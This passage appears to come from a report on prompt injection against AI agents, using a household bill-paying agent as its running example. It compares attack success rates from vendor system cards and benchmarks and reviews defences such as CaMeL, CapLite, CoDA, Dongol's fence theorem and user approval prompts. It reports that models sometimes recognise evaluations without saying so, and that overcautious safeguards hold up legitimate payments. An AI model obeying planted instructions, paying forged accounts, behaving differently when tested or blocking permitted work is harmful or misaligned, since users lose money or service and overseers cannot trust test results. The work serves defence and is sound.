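Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and its results depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment all failed. When the agent operated a screen with thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

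Those last two percentages, 79% and 57%, match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of screen-control scenarios in Anthropic's later cards. If the February test was the same size, each scenario accounted for about seven percentage points, and the safeguards prevented attacks from succeeding in three scenarios.

### Claude Opus 5 in July 2026

The July card uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark for comparisons between companies. Gray Swan built it with several model makers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws on public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they carried over well from one model to another. The attackers' goals included stealing private data, destroying data and making payments that the user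 did not intend.

An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, about the same as for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models reached 30.4% and 43.9%. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate for a model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards and the others ran with whatever safeguards their public versions include, so the difference in safeguards did not favour Claude.

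The result that drew headlines came from a different test, which Anthropic designed itself. It has 129 scenarios in which an agent using a web browser always encounters the attack, with ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. With all safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when thinking was on and 15 when it was off.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this as a possible solution to the biggest security flaw in AI agents, while stressing that the zero holds only with auto mode. The article credits the combination of the model and the protective software, but the other rows of Anthropic's table suggest that most of the protection came from the software. Attackers hijacked Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. They hijacked Opus 4.8 in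 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with the same two layers of protection, which made it almost as safe as Opus 5.

Zero out of 129 is also an imprecise estimate. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But the scenarios were not a random sample. When Anthropic reported on a revised set of 110 scenarios in September, it explained that the attacks came from testing against the older Opus 4.7. Auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5, but nobody had developed those attacks against Opus 5.

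### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The relation between the figures for one attempt and those for 15 is less obvious than it looks. The figures for 15 may seem more relevant because a thief can send more than one email.

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured figure was 20.0%, roughly half that.

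The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The 3.1% is an average over all scenarios. Repeated successes in an easy scenario don't add to the number of scenarios broken, and in a hard one even the fifteenth attempt fails. Both numbers would fit if attacks never succeed in 78% of scenarios and each attempt has a 14% chance of success in the other 22%. A single attempt would then succeed about 3.1% of the time on average, and 15 attempts would break about 20% of the scenarios.

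The real mixture is no doubt messier, but the two accounts predict very different results over 200 attempts. An attacker with a constant 3.1% chance per attempt would break 99.8% of scenarios, while under the mixture the attacker would never break more than 22%. Success rates in the older results also level off as attempts increase. At 4.7% per attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would have succeeded 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. At 17.8%, at least one of 200 independent attempts on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded, but all of them failed in about a fifth of cases.

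The same pattern could also appear because the 15 attacks resemble one another. A model that ignores the first would then probably ignore the rest, and the scenario would look immune until someone tried a different kind of attack.

The flattening helps a household facing one persistent thief, but it does nothing against a thief who sends a single email to each of many households, because the number of successes then depends only on the average success rate. If the benchmark's rates carried over to real inboxes, 10,000 such emails would hijack about 310 agents if the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 20 if they ran on Opus 5. A thief could raise the success rate by finding out which products belong to the vulnerable 22% and writing only to their customers.

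### A stronger attacker in September

By September Gray Swan had enlarged its benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, more than double the July figure, although the model had not become weaker. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

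Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a screen, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. No attack succeeded when the model called tools directly, as the bills agent does. Giving that agent a narrow payment tool instead of a browser therefore probably makes it harder to hijack, as well as making its requests easier to check.

The same card contains much worse results. To test coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that improves through automated search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In September Anthropic reported results for a new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the figures for Opus 5 with thinking on.

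| Coding test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Earlier attacker, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The last two rows differ only in the attacker, but the success rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. Probes stopped most attempts, but 18% still succeeded, so an attacker would typically need only five or six tries. Without probes, attacks on Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, succeeded 19.47% of the time, far less often than those on Opus 5, though attackers still succeeded at least once in 36 of its 40 scenarios.

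Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but an unrealistic threat, because the attacker was tested on the same scenarios it trained on. It argues that real attackers do not know how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument is weaker for a consumer product than for a company's private system, because anyone can subscribe to a bill-paying agent, fill their own inbox and practise on it for weeks. The attacker would still not know what else is in the victim's inbox or how the victim worded the request, but might need only one attempt on the victim.

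The rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68% between the first two rows because the September tests were the first in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for hacking and other misuse, and when one flags a request, the product can pass it to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in this test, and in July attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded more than ten times as often as attacks on Opus 5.

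Fable 5.1 was affected even more. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against it. Every success came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, or it may have faced weaker attacks because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Either way, the safeguard against hacking requests had made the product easier to take over, and tests of the model alone would have missed this. An agent that pays bills should rarely trigger this handover, which happened in under 10% of the benchmark's tool-use and screen-control runs.

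Later in September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But of the models tested as coding and screen-control agents, it refused malicious requests least often. This is a separate weakness, because a model that resists strangers' instructions can still comply with a user who means harm.

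### A test from a company with the opposite interest

Anthropic benefits when its models look safe, whereas PromptArmor, a security company that focuses on the risks of AI products bought from vendors, benefits when models look vulnerable. PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* test as having the highest attack success rates on models from every leading provider. The company took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It then planted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission.

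Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. These are some of the results, at a setting of five attempts and with PromptArmor's own margins of error:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
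| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

PromptArmor's figure for Opus 5 is five times the 2.0% in Anthropic's July card, even though PromptArmor used a third as many attempts. Its longer tasks and newer attacks may explain part of the gap, and its aim of finding attacks that work may explain another part. In both tests, Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that finding deserves some trust because the two companies have opposing interests. The order at the top of PromptArmor's table is less trustworthy because the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, as do those for the two Gemini models.

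Other companies in the table also appear to have made progress. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. But newer models are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did worse than the earlier Kimi K3, which scored 31.4%. A household that uses a bills agent may not know which of these models it runs on, or when the maker switches to another.

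### What the tests leave out

Schneier responded to the July benchmark chart by saying that the general problem is insoluble but specific defences are improving. Both claims have held up reasonably well. Anthropic's models kept improving against a fixed collection of attacks, but within two months a better-trained attacker was breaking every coding scenario. This does not prove that the general problem is insoluble. One reader replied that the paper behind the insolubility claim concerned jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules.

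Another reader, Clive Robinson, pointed out that a model's weights often stay the same for months, so an attack that works will keep working until the company changes them. Companies can update probes and classifiers sooner if they learn of the attack. A system card describes resistance around the time of release, but attackers can keep studying the model for as long as it is in use.

Makers also choose which tests to run and how to describe them. The day after the Opus 5 card appeared, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". That was true on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the same card Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the coding test and in the browser test without safeguards. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack its newest model directly, through a bug bounty, but it was still setting up the one for Opus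 5 when it published the card. However, Anthropic did publish the 90.93% figure, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to flatter its products.

Models may also behave differently when tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, and found signs that the model sometimes recognises an evaluation without mentioning it. Nobody has established how much this affects the attack figures. If it makes the model more suspicious of planted text during tests, attacks would succeed more often in real use than in testing.

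An attack success rate also doesn't measure whether an agent is too cautious. An agent that never paid anyone would score zero, the best possible result. Paying the plumber who really has changed banks matters as much to the household as stopping the forger. If a maker reports only blocked attacks, the household can't tell how many honest invoices the safeguards would hold up.

Most of these tests measure whether a model obeys a planted instruction. The forged plumber's invoice contains no such instruction and succeeds if the agent accepts a claim it cannot verify. In the September card, Anthropic's audit of the model's general conduct found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 does, though the audit did not involve payments.

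## Can rules outside the model enforce a policy the model cannot break?

Even when attackers fool the model, engineers can still use ordinary code to limit what its requests can do. The simplest rule, which David C relays, is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote what it reads. This rule would prevent every payment if it applied to the whole bills agent, but designers can apply it to only part of the agent by splitting it so that only the part that never reads strangers' messages can act.

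*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named slots, and the privileged model can have a slot's contents shown to the user without reading them. A command hidden in an email therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot carry it out.

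Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich later found a gap in this design, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The quarantined model has to find the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model will then send the document there without having read the attack. The forged plumber's email exploits the same gap, since the thief only needs to supply an account number.

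### How CaMeL works

The researchers' answer was CaMeL (2025), short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps Willison's two models and adds ordinary code that runs the plan and tracks where every value came from. Willison's account and that of Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, describe these steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
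2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
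5. Before each tool call, a policy (a few lines of code) inspects the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. A product can also ask the user at this point.

If the householder asks for the bills to be paid, the privileged model might write this program:

```
for email in find_emails("unpaid bills"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", email)
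    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The program is complete before any model reads an email, so nothing in an email can add a line to it. Suppose the forged invoice contains a hidden command to send $200 to the thief. The quarantined model may well follow the command, but it can only return the thief's account number and the figure 200. If the invoice contains only the lie about a change of bank, the model returns the same account number and the figure 140. In both cases the interpreter labels the account number as coming from an email, and the payment policy blocks the call on the program's last line because that source is untrusted.

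The check ignores the wording of the email, so it stops a lie as easily as a command. In the proof about two situations that look the same, this policy sets the probability of paying to zero, so the thief gets nothing, but the honest plumber and anyone else who really changes banks have to wait.

A policy that refused every account number found in an email would be unworkable for a household, since the phone company's account number may also arrive by email. Willison describes a more practical policy for sending email, in which the software sends messages to known addresses and asks the user about unknown ones. A payment policy could similarly check each account number against the householder's list of approved payees.

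The amount is also a problem. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules for bank transfers forbids deriving either the recipient or the amount from untrusted text. If the phone and water companies each bill monthly and the plumber comes twice a year, the householder would have to approve 26 payments a year under that rule. A policy that checked only the account, and left amounts to a spending cap, would require about three approvals in the first year and another whenever a payee changed banks. An attacker could still inflate the plumber's bill under this policy, but the money would go to the real plumber.

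With labels that record who may read each value, a policy can keep anything derived from the householder's medical letters out of an email to the plumber, which no spending cap can do.

Two harsh critics of earlier defences praised CaMeL. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it seemed an important advance, and Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. CaMeL's designers were more reserved. They wrote that prompt injection is still not solved, partly because users have to write and update security policies.

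The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database that one of them read. When the text reached another agent, that agent treated the whole message as its user's request and included the attacker's instruction in its plan. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which keeps the labels attached when one agent passes a message to another. A business that has one agent read invoices and another pay them would need a similar separation.

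### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turned the same idea into a general principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, so they describe six ways to build narrower agents.

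| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, for code or another model to combine | Get the attacker's own document wrongly classified |
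| Dual LLM | A privileged model acts and a quarantined model reads | Supply a false value |
| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change text that the program passes on, unless a policy forbids it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has used it to choose an action | Influence that choice |

An action selector could have a preset action for paying the usual phone bill, but it couldn't read the bill to find the amount. Context minimisation is mainly for cases where the user's own prompt may be malicious, such as when a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. For an assistant that handles email, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the patterns that use a plan or a quarantined model, except map-reduce.

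Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into answering yes, but they point out that the attacker could get the same result by submitting an actual invoice. The pattern therefore reduces prompt injection to ordinary invoice fraud. That is progress because accounts departments already have procedures for invoice fraud, but a household that pays whatever looks like an invoice has none.

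### When a model writes its own rules

Many systems have the agent's own model write the plans and policies that the code enforces. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can do this. Small models matter because they can run on a laptop or phone, which would keep the inbox off other people's computers.

They used 15 openly available models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, or numerical weights. Each model attempted tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel, while attackers' instructions waited in the emails, files and web pages it read. Besides CaMeL, Xu and colleagues tested three defences that rely on something the model writes. In Progent the model writes a policy for tool calls, in IPIGuard a graph of the calls it plans to make, and in DRIFT an expected sequence of calls with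 a checklist for their inputs. They also tested their own system, CapLite. These are averages over the 15 models:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
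| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

The models wrote poor rules. Attacks got past Progent's policies on 14 of the 15 models, even though the same policies blocked 25% to 77% of the emails, payments and other changes the agents attempted while under attack. Larger models did no better. Within one family, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more often and their policies did not offset this.

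CaMeL failed in a safer way. Its designers had written the policies themselves, so a small model's mistakes mostly produced programs that would not run. One model produced no working program in 68% of its attempts. A household would much rather have an agent that fails to pay the phone bill than one that pays a thief, but it would soon stop using either.

CapLite uses fixed rules outside the model to control what an agent can change. The rules sort tools into those that only read and those that change something, by looking for verbs such as "get" or "pay" in their names and descriptions. A planner that has seen only the user's request then commits to a list of changes, such as payments to make or emails to send. The agent can look things up afterwards, but it cannot add to the list. Before each change, code checks every input that determines whom or what the change affects, such as a payee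 or an amount. If any of these values does not appear exactly in the user's request, the code refuses the change or asks the user to confirm it.

None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded. This is better evidence than the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack got past Claude Opus 5's auto mode. The browser result depended on how the model and its classifiers responded to the attacks Anthropic happened to try. CapLite's code would refuse a payee the user had not named even if the model obeyed every attacker, so the attacks mainly confirm that the code works as designed.

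The guarantee does not cover dates, the wording of messages or what the agent tells its user. Xu and colleagues excluded attacks that only tried to plant a sentence in the agent's final answer, because CapLite does not defend against them. A forged email could still lead the agent to tell its user that the plumber had phoned to confirm the new account.

A bills agent using CapLite would also have to ask about every payment, because a request to pay the household bills in the inbox includes no payee, account or amount for the code to match. When Xu and colleagues removed the check, the task completion rate rose by 5.6 percentage points across the eight models they tested, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

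### The fence theorem

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that a strict form of the privilege-drop rule works. The proof compares what an attacker can learn from an agent with what the attacker could learn from an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor (the code that allows or refuses each tool call), but its model never obeys untrusted text.

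The agent leaks the difference between two possible values of a private fact if an attacker can send it an input that makes its visible messages depend on which value is true. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of values whose difference it leaks, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart.

The comparison is useful because many agents disclose things on purpose. If the householder's agent tells any tradesman who asks when somebody will be home, an attacker who extracts this by prompt injection learns nothing they couldn't have learned by asking. But the agent is not relatively secure if an injection can extract a password-reset code, which the plan never sends to anyone.

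Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an agent is designed to tell anyone whether their guess at a PIN is correct. For any two PINs, some guess gets a different answer for each, so the agent would count as relatively secure even if an injection made it send the PIN itself. Dongol gives a stricter definition without this weakness, and the fence described next satisfies both definitions.

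A fence is a rule in the monitor that takes away every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol's theorem is that an agent with a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan, provided that nothing gives the tools back. It holds however the model interprets the text it reads, on three conditions:

- Each injection produces a single tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on private data or on the monitor's responses.
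- The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

Isabelle, a proof-checking program, has verified the theorem and the rest of Dongol's theory and examples, which together run to about 31,600 lines. Any remaining doubt is about whether a real product meets the theorem's assumptions, for instance that every tool call goes through the monitor and that no memory of untrusted text carries over between sessions.

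A rule that blocks an agent's payment tool after it reads a bill makes the agent less useful, because it cannot then pay the bill. Relative security does not measure this loss of usefulness, because the reference agent is under the same rule and cannot pay either. A monitor that refused every request would pass the test perfectly, so a developer has to measure usefulness separately.

The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along, such as the bills agent as first described, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. It also covers only leaks. It can therefore help protect the household's medical letters but not its money, since a payment of $140 to a thief need not reveal anything private.

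Dongol also worked through 25 small test cases, some of which expose weaknesses in popular safeguards. Marking untrusted text for the model gives no protection if the model ignores the marking. A limit of one outgoing message fails if an injection can use it up before the agent sends its planned reply. CaMeL's usual labels can miss a leak when the program uses a private fact to choose between two harmless messages, because the message sent has no private label even though the choice reveals that fact. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to catch this, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

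Dongol draws six rules for monitors from these cases:

1. Remove the dangerous tools at the first untrusted read.
2. Control what the agent reads as well as what it does.
3. Have the user approve an exact call, rather than the general use of a tool.
4. Use up any budget before untrusted text arrives.
5. Restore tools only in a fresh session.
6. Do not let refusals reveal what the agent tried to send.

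An agent that pays bills cannot follow the rule about budgets, because it has to read a bill before paying it. Starting a fresh session for each bill is easier, and would prevent a command hidden in a plumber's email from affecting the payment to the phone company.

### Limiting what the model can write

The systems above let the model propose any request and then refuse some of them. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDA, a system that prevents the model from writing a forbidden request at all. CoDA works with diffusion language models, which start with a noisy or blank draft and refine it over many steps, whereas most language models write one token after another. At each step, CoDA finds the tool name and the sensitive inputs in the current draft and rules out any tokens that could not form a permitted value. If the policy allows payments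 only to Alice, the model can't finish writing a payment to Eve.

Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo's banking tasks against an attacker who could revise each attack up to 100 times. The model was DiffusionGemma, and the policies came from several sources:

| Source of the policies | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Drafted by a model, then revised and checked by people | 0% | 44.4% |
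| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |

Good policies stopped every attack but reduced usefulness by about ten percentage points. The policies that leading models wrote on their own recovered most of those points but let roughly one attack in ten succeed, so even leading models can write poor policies. Having models write policies is cheap, since each of the three models covered all 97 AgentDojo tasks for under $4, but people had to revise the good policies over several rounds.

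Checked policies don't always make an agent less useful. On the travel tasks, attacks distracted the unprotected agent, and it completed only 25.2% of its work, compared with 68.8% with the policies in place.

CoDA and CapLite both had attack success rates of zero in their best tests, but only CapLite protects a user whose request names no payee. In banking, CoDA takes the permitted payees from the user's request. If the request names none, as when a user asks it to pay the bills in an inbox, CoDA stops limiting payees and the agent can pay any account it finds. CapLite stops and asks in the same situation.

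One of the banking examples also shows how CoDA's agent could record a false fact. A user asks the agent to read a letter from the landlord and update an address. The unprotected agent follows an instruction planted in the letter to redirect a recurring payment. CoDA's agent does not follow it and correctly updates the address. But if someone had forged the whole letter, CoDA's agent would have recorded the false address, because CoDA's banking rules protect payees and passwords but not addresses.

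### Does isolation block too much?

The obvious objection to all these designs is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Willison's 2023 proposal began with a user asking an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items in an email from Julia. Paying the plumber's invoice also requires the agent to act on what it reads.

Nikolaou and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave CaMeL and their extension the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Both systems blocked 17 of these legitimate tasks. They blocked six of the 16 banking tasks and none of the 20 travel tasks. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably complete many of those 22 but fewer of the 17, because even a model that plans well has to get the account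 number from the bill.

So the complaint is justified, particularly for payments. But a product can ask the user about a blocked payment, so the payment may still go through. Xu and colleagues counted every question CapLite asked as a failure because nobody was there to answer, yet these questions made up only 8% to 12% of its failures. In 43% of the failures, the small model had left a necessary action out of its plan.

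Some of the loss in usefulness is also shrinking as models improve. Among the small models that Xu and colleagues tested under attack, CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed from 56.0% to 7.3% with Granite-4.2-8B, the model that usually failed to write a working program. With Gemma-4-12B, which writes them reliably, the share fell only from 63.4% to 55.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that the loss from their multi-agent version tends to shrink with more capable models. However, *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL still takes significantly longer than simple filters, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

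The work of writing the policies may be harder to reduce. CaMeL needed 28 policies for the tools that change something in AgentDojo's four simulated settings, and a real household's apps would need more. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. A bank or the agent's maker could write sensible defaults instead, so that the household would only have to maintain its list of payees.

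A policy can also be relaxed where a mistake would do little harm. An agent can safely add items from Julia's email to a to-do list, because the user will read the list and can delete a false item. This stops being safe if another agent later treats the list as the user's instructions, which is how the attack on connected CaMeL agents worked.

Isolation cannot make some requests safe. If the householder tells the agent to do whatever the landlord's letter asks, the letter's text has to determine the agent's actions, which is what isolation is meant to prevent. An agent with access to money should refuse this request, or at least show the householder the proposed actions before taking them.

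CaMeLoT can also express rules about the order of actions, such as requiring the agent to get confirmation of a new account before paying it. CaMeL's own policies don't express such rules naturally because they inspect one call at a time. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan against the rules before it makes any tool call, and if the plan fails, the model receives an explanation and can try again. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had made deliberately unsafe, such as one that disconnected a computer without approval, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The score is unsurprising because Nikolaou and colleagues chose the cases to demonstrate the new rules, but it does show that a payment to the plumber's new account could wait for confirmation without blocking the phone bill.

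### Which abilities can have a guarantee

Code can guarantee that an action stays within the rules if a trusted person has set its sensitive details in advance and every route to the action passes through the code's check. Payments to a confirmed list of accounts meet both conditions. So do password changes under CaMeL's policy, which requires that the user typed the new password. For outgoing email, code can guarantee who receives a message and, if the data is labeled, restrict whose private data goes into it, but it cannot guarantee that the message is true.

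Agents that operate a screen are much harder to cover, because a click has no named payee or amount for these systems to inspect. According to Dongol, a browser outside the monitor's control breaks the theorem's assumptions. A maker who wants a guarantee for payments should therefore keep the agent out of the bank's website.

Rules outside the model can give only a partial guarantee for a general assistant that decides each step from what it has just read. Its makers can put strict checks on a few dangerous tools, but everything else the assistant does depends on the model's resistance to manipulation. This may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but much less so for managing an inbox that receives password-reset emails.

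When an email from the plumber gives a new account for the $140 payment, code can only hold the money until somebody confirms the account. If the email is forged and the householder confirms the account without calling the plumber, the code will pay the thief.

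## Does asking the user to approve each action protect them?

Before a payment went to the plumber's new account, the householder would normally get an approval prompt, a message asking for a yes or no. Such prompts are probably the most common safeguard for agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval just before the agent acts.

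Instead of asking the user to approve every action, software can have a second model review each one and either block those that look wrong or refer them to the user. Users can also set standing rules, such as never letting the agent delete anything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents often forced users to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model they could barely see or control. Standing rules look like a good alternative, because the user makes each decision once and the software applies it.

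### An experiment with 113 people

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested all three designs on 113 people in the US who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages. The study did not include an attacker, so it measured protection only against overreach.

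One group approved or denied each action themselves. For the second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight to run and referring ten to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | User approves each action | Model review | Standing rules |
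|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from model review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

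The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the user each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 excess actions under standing rules, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked no required action. They could not have known that when they wrote the rule, so it was reasonable to leave the decision open.

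These are the shares of prompts that participants approved for each excess action:

| Excess action | User approves each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
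| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The right-hand column is hard to compare with the others because people who chose "never" saw no prompt and so are not counted in it. But their refusals still count as blocked actions, so leaving them out of the column cannot explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Yan's data do not show why people who had written rules approved more.

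The result for model review was also discouraging. The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Even a reviewer that catches every excess action gives limited protection if users then approve many of those actions.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as excessive if the tasks did not call for it, even if the participant welcomed it, and someone who accepts $12 insurance may want it. It is more worrying that participants approved kinds of action they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take. Under standing rules, 56 of the later prompts concerned such actions, and participants approved 24 of them.

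The study has other limits. The session took about 11 minutes and nobody's money or messages were at stake, so people might be more careful with a real bank account. The four categories were broad, and narrower rules might have settled more decisions. The designs also differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap with per-action approval was larger among those originally randomised, at 25.0 points.

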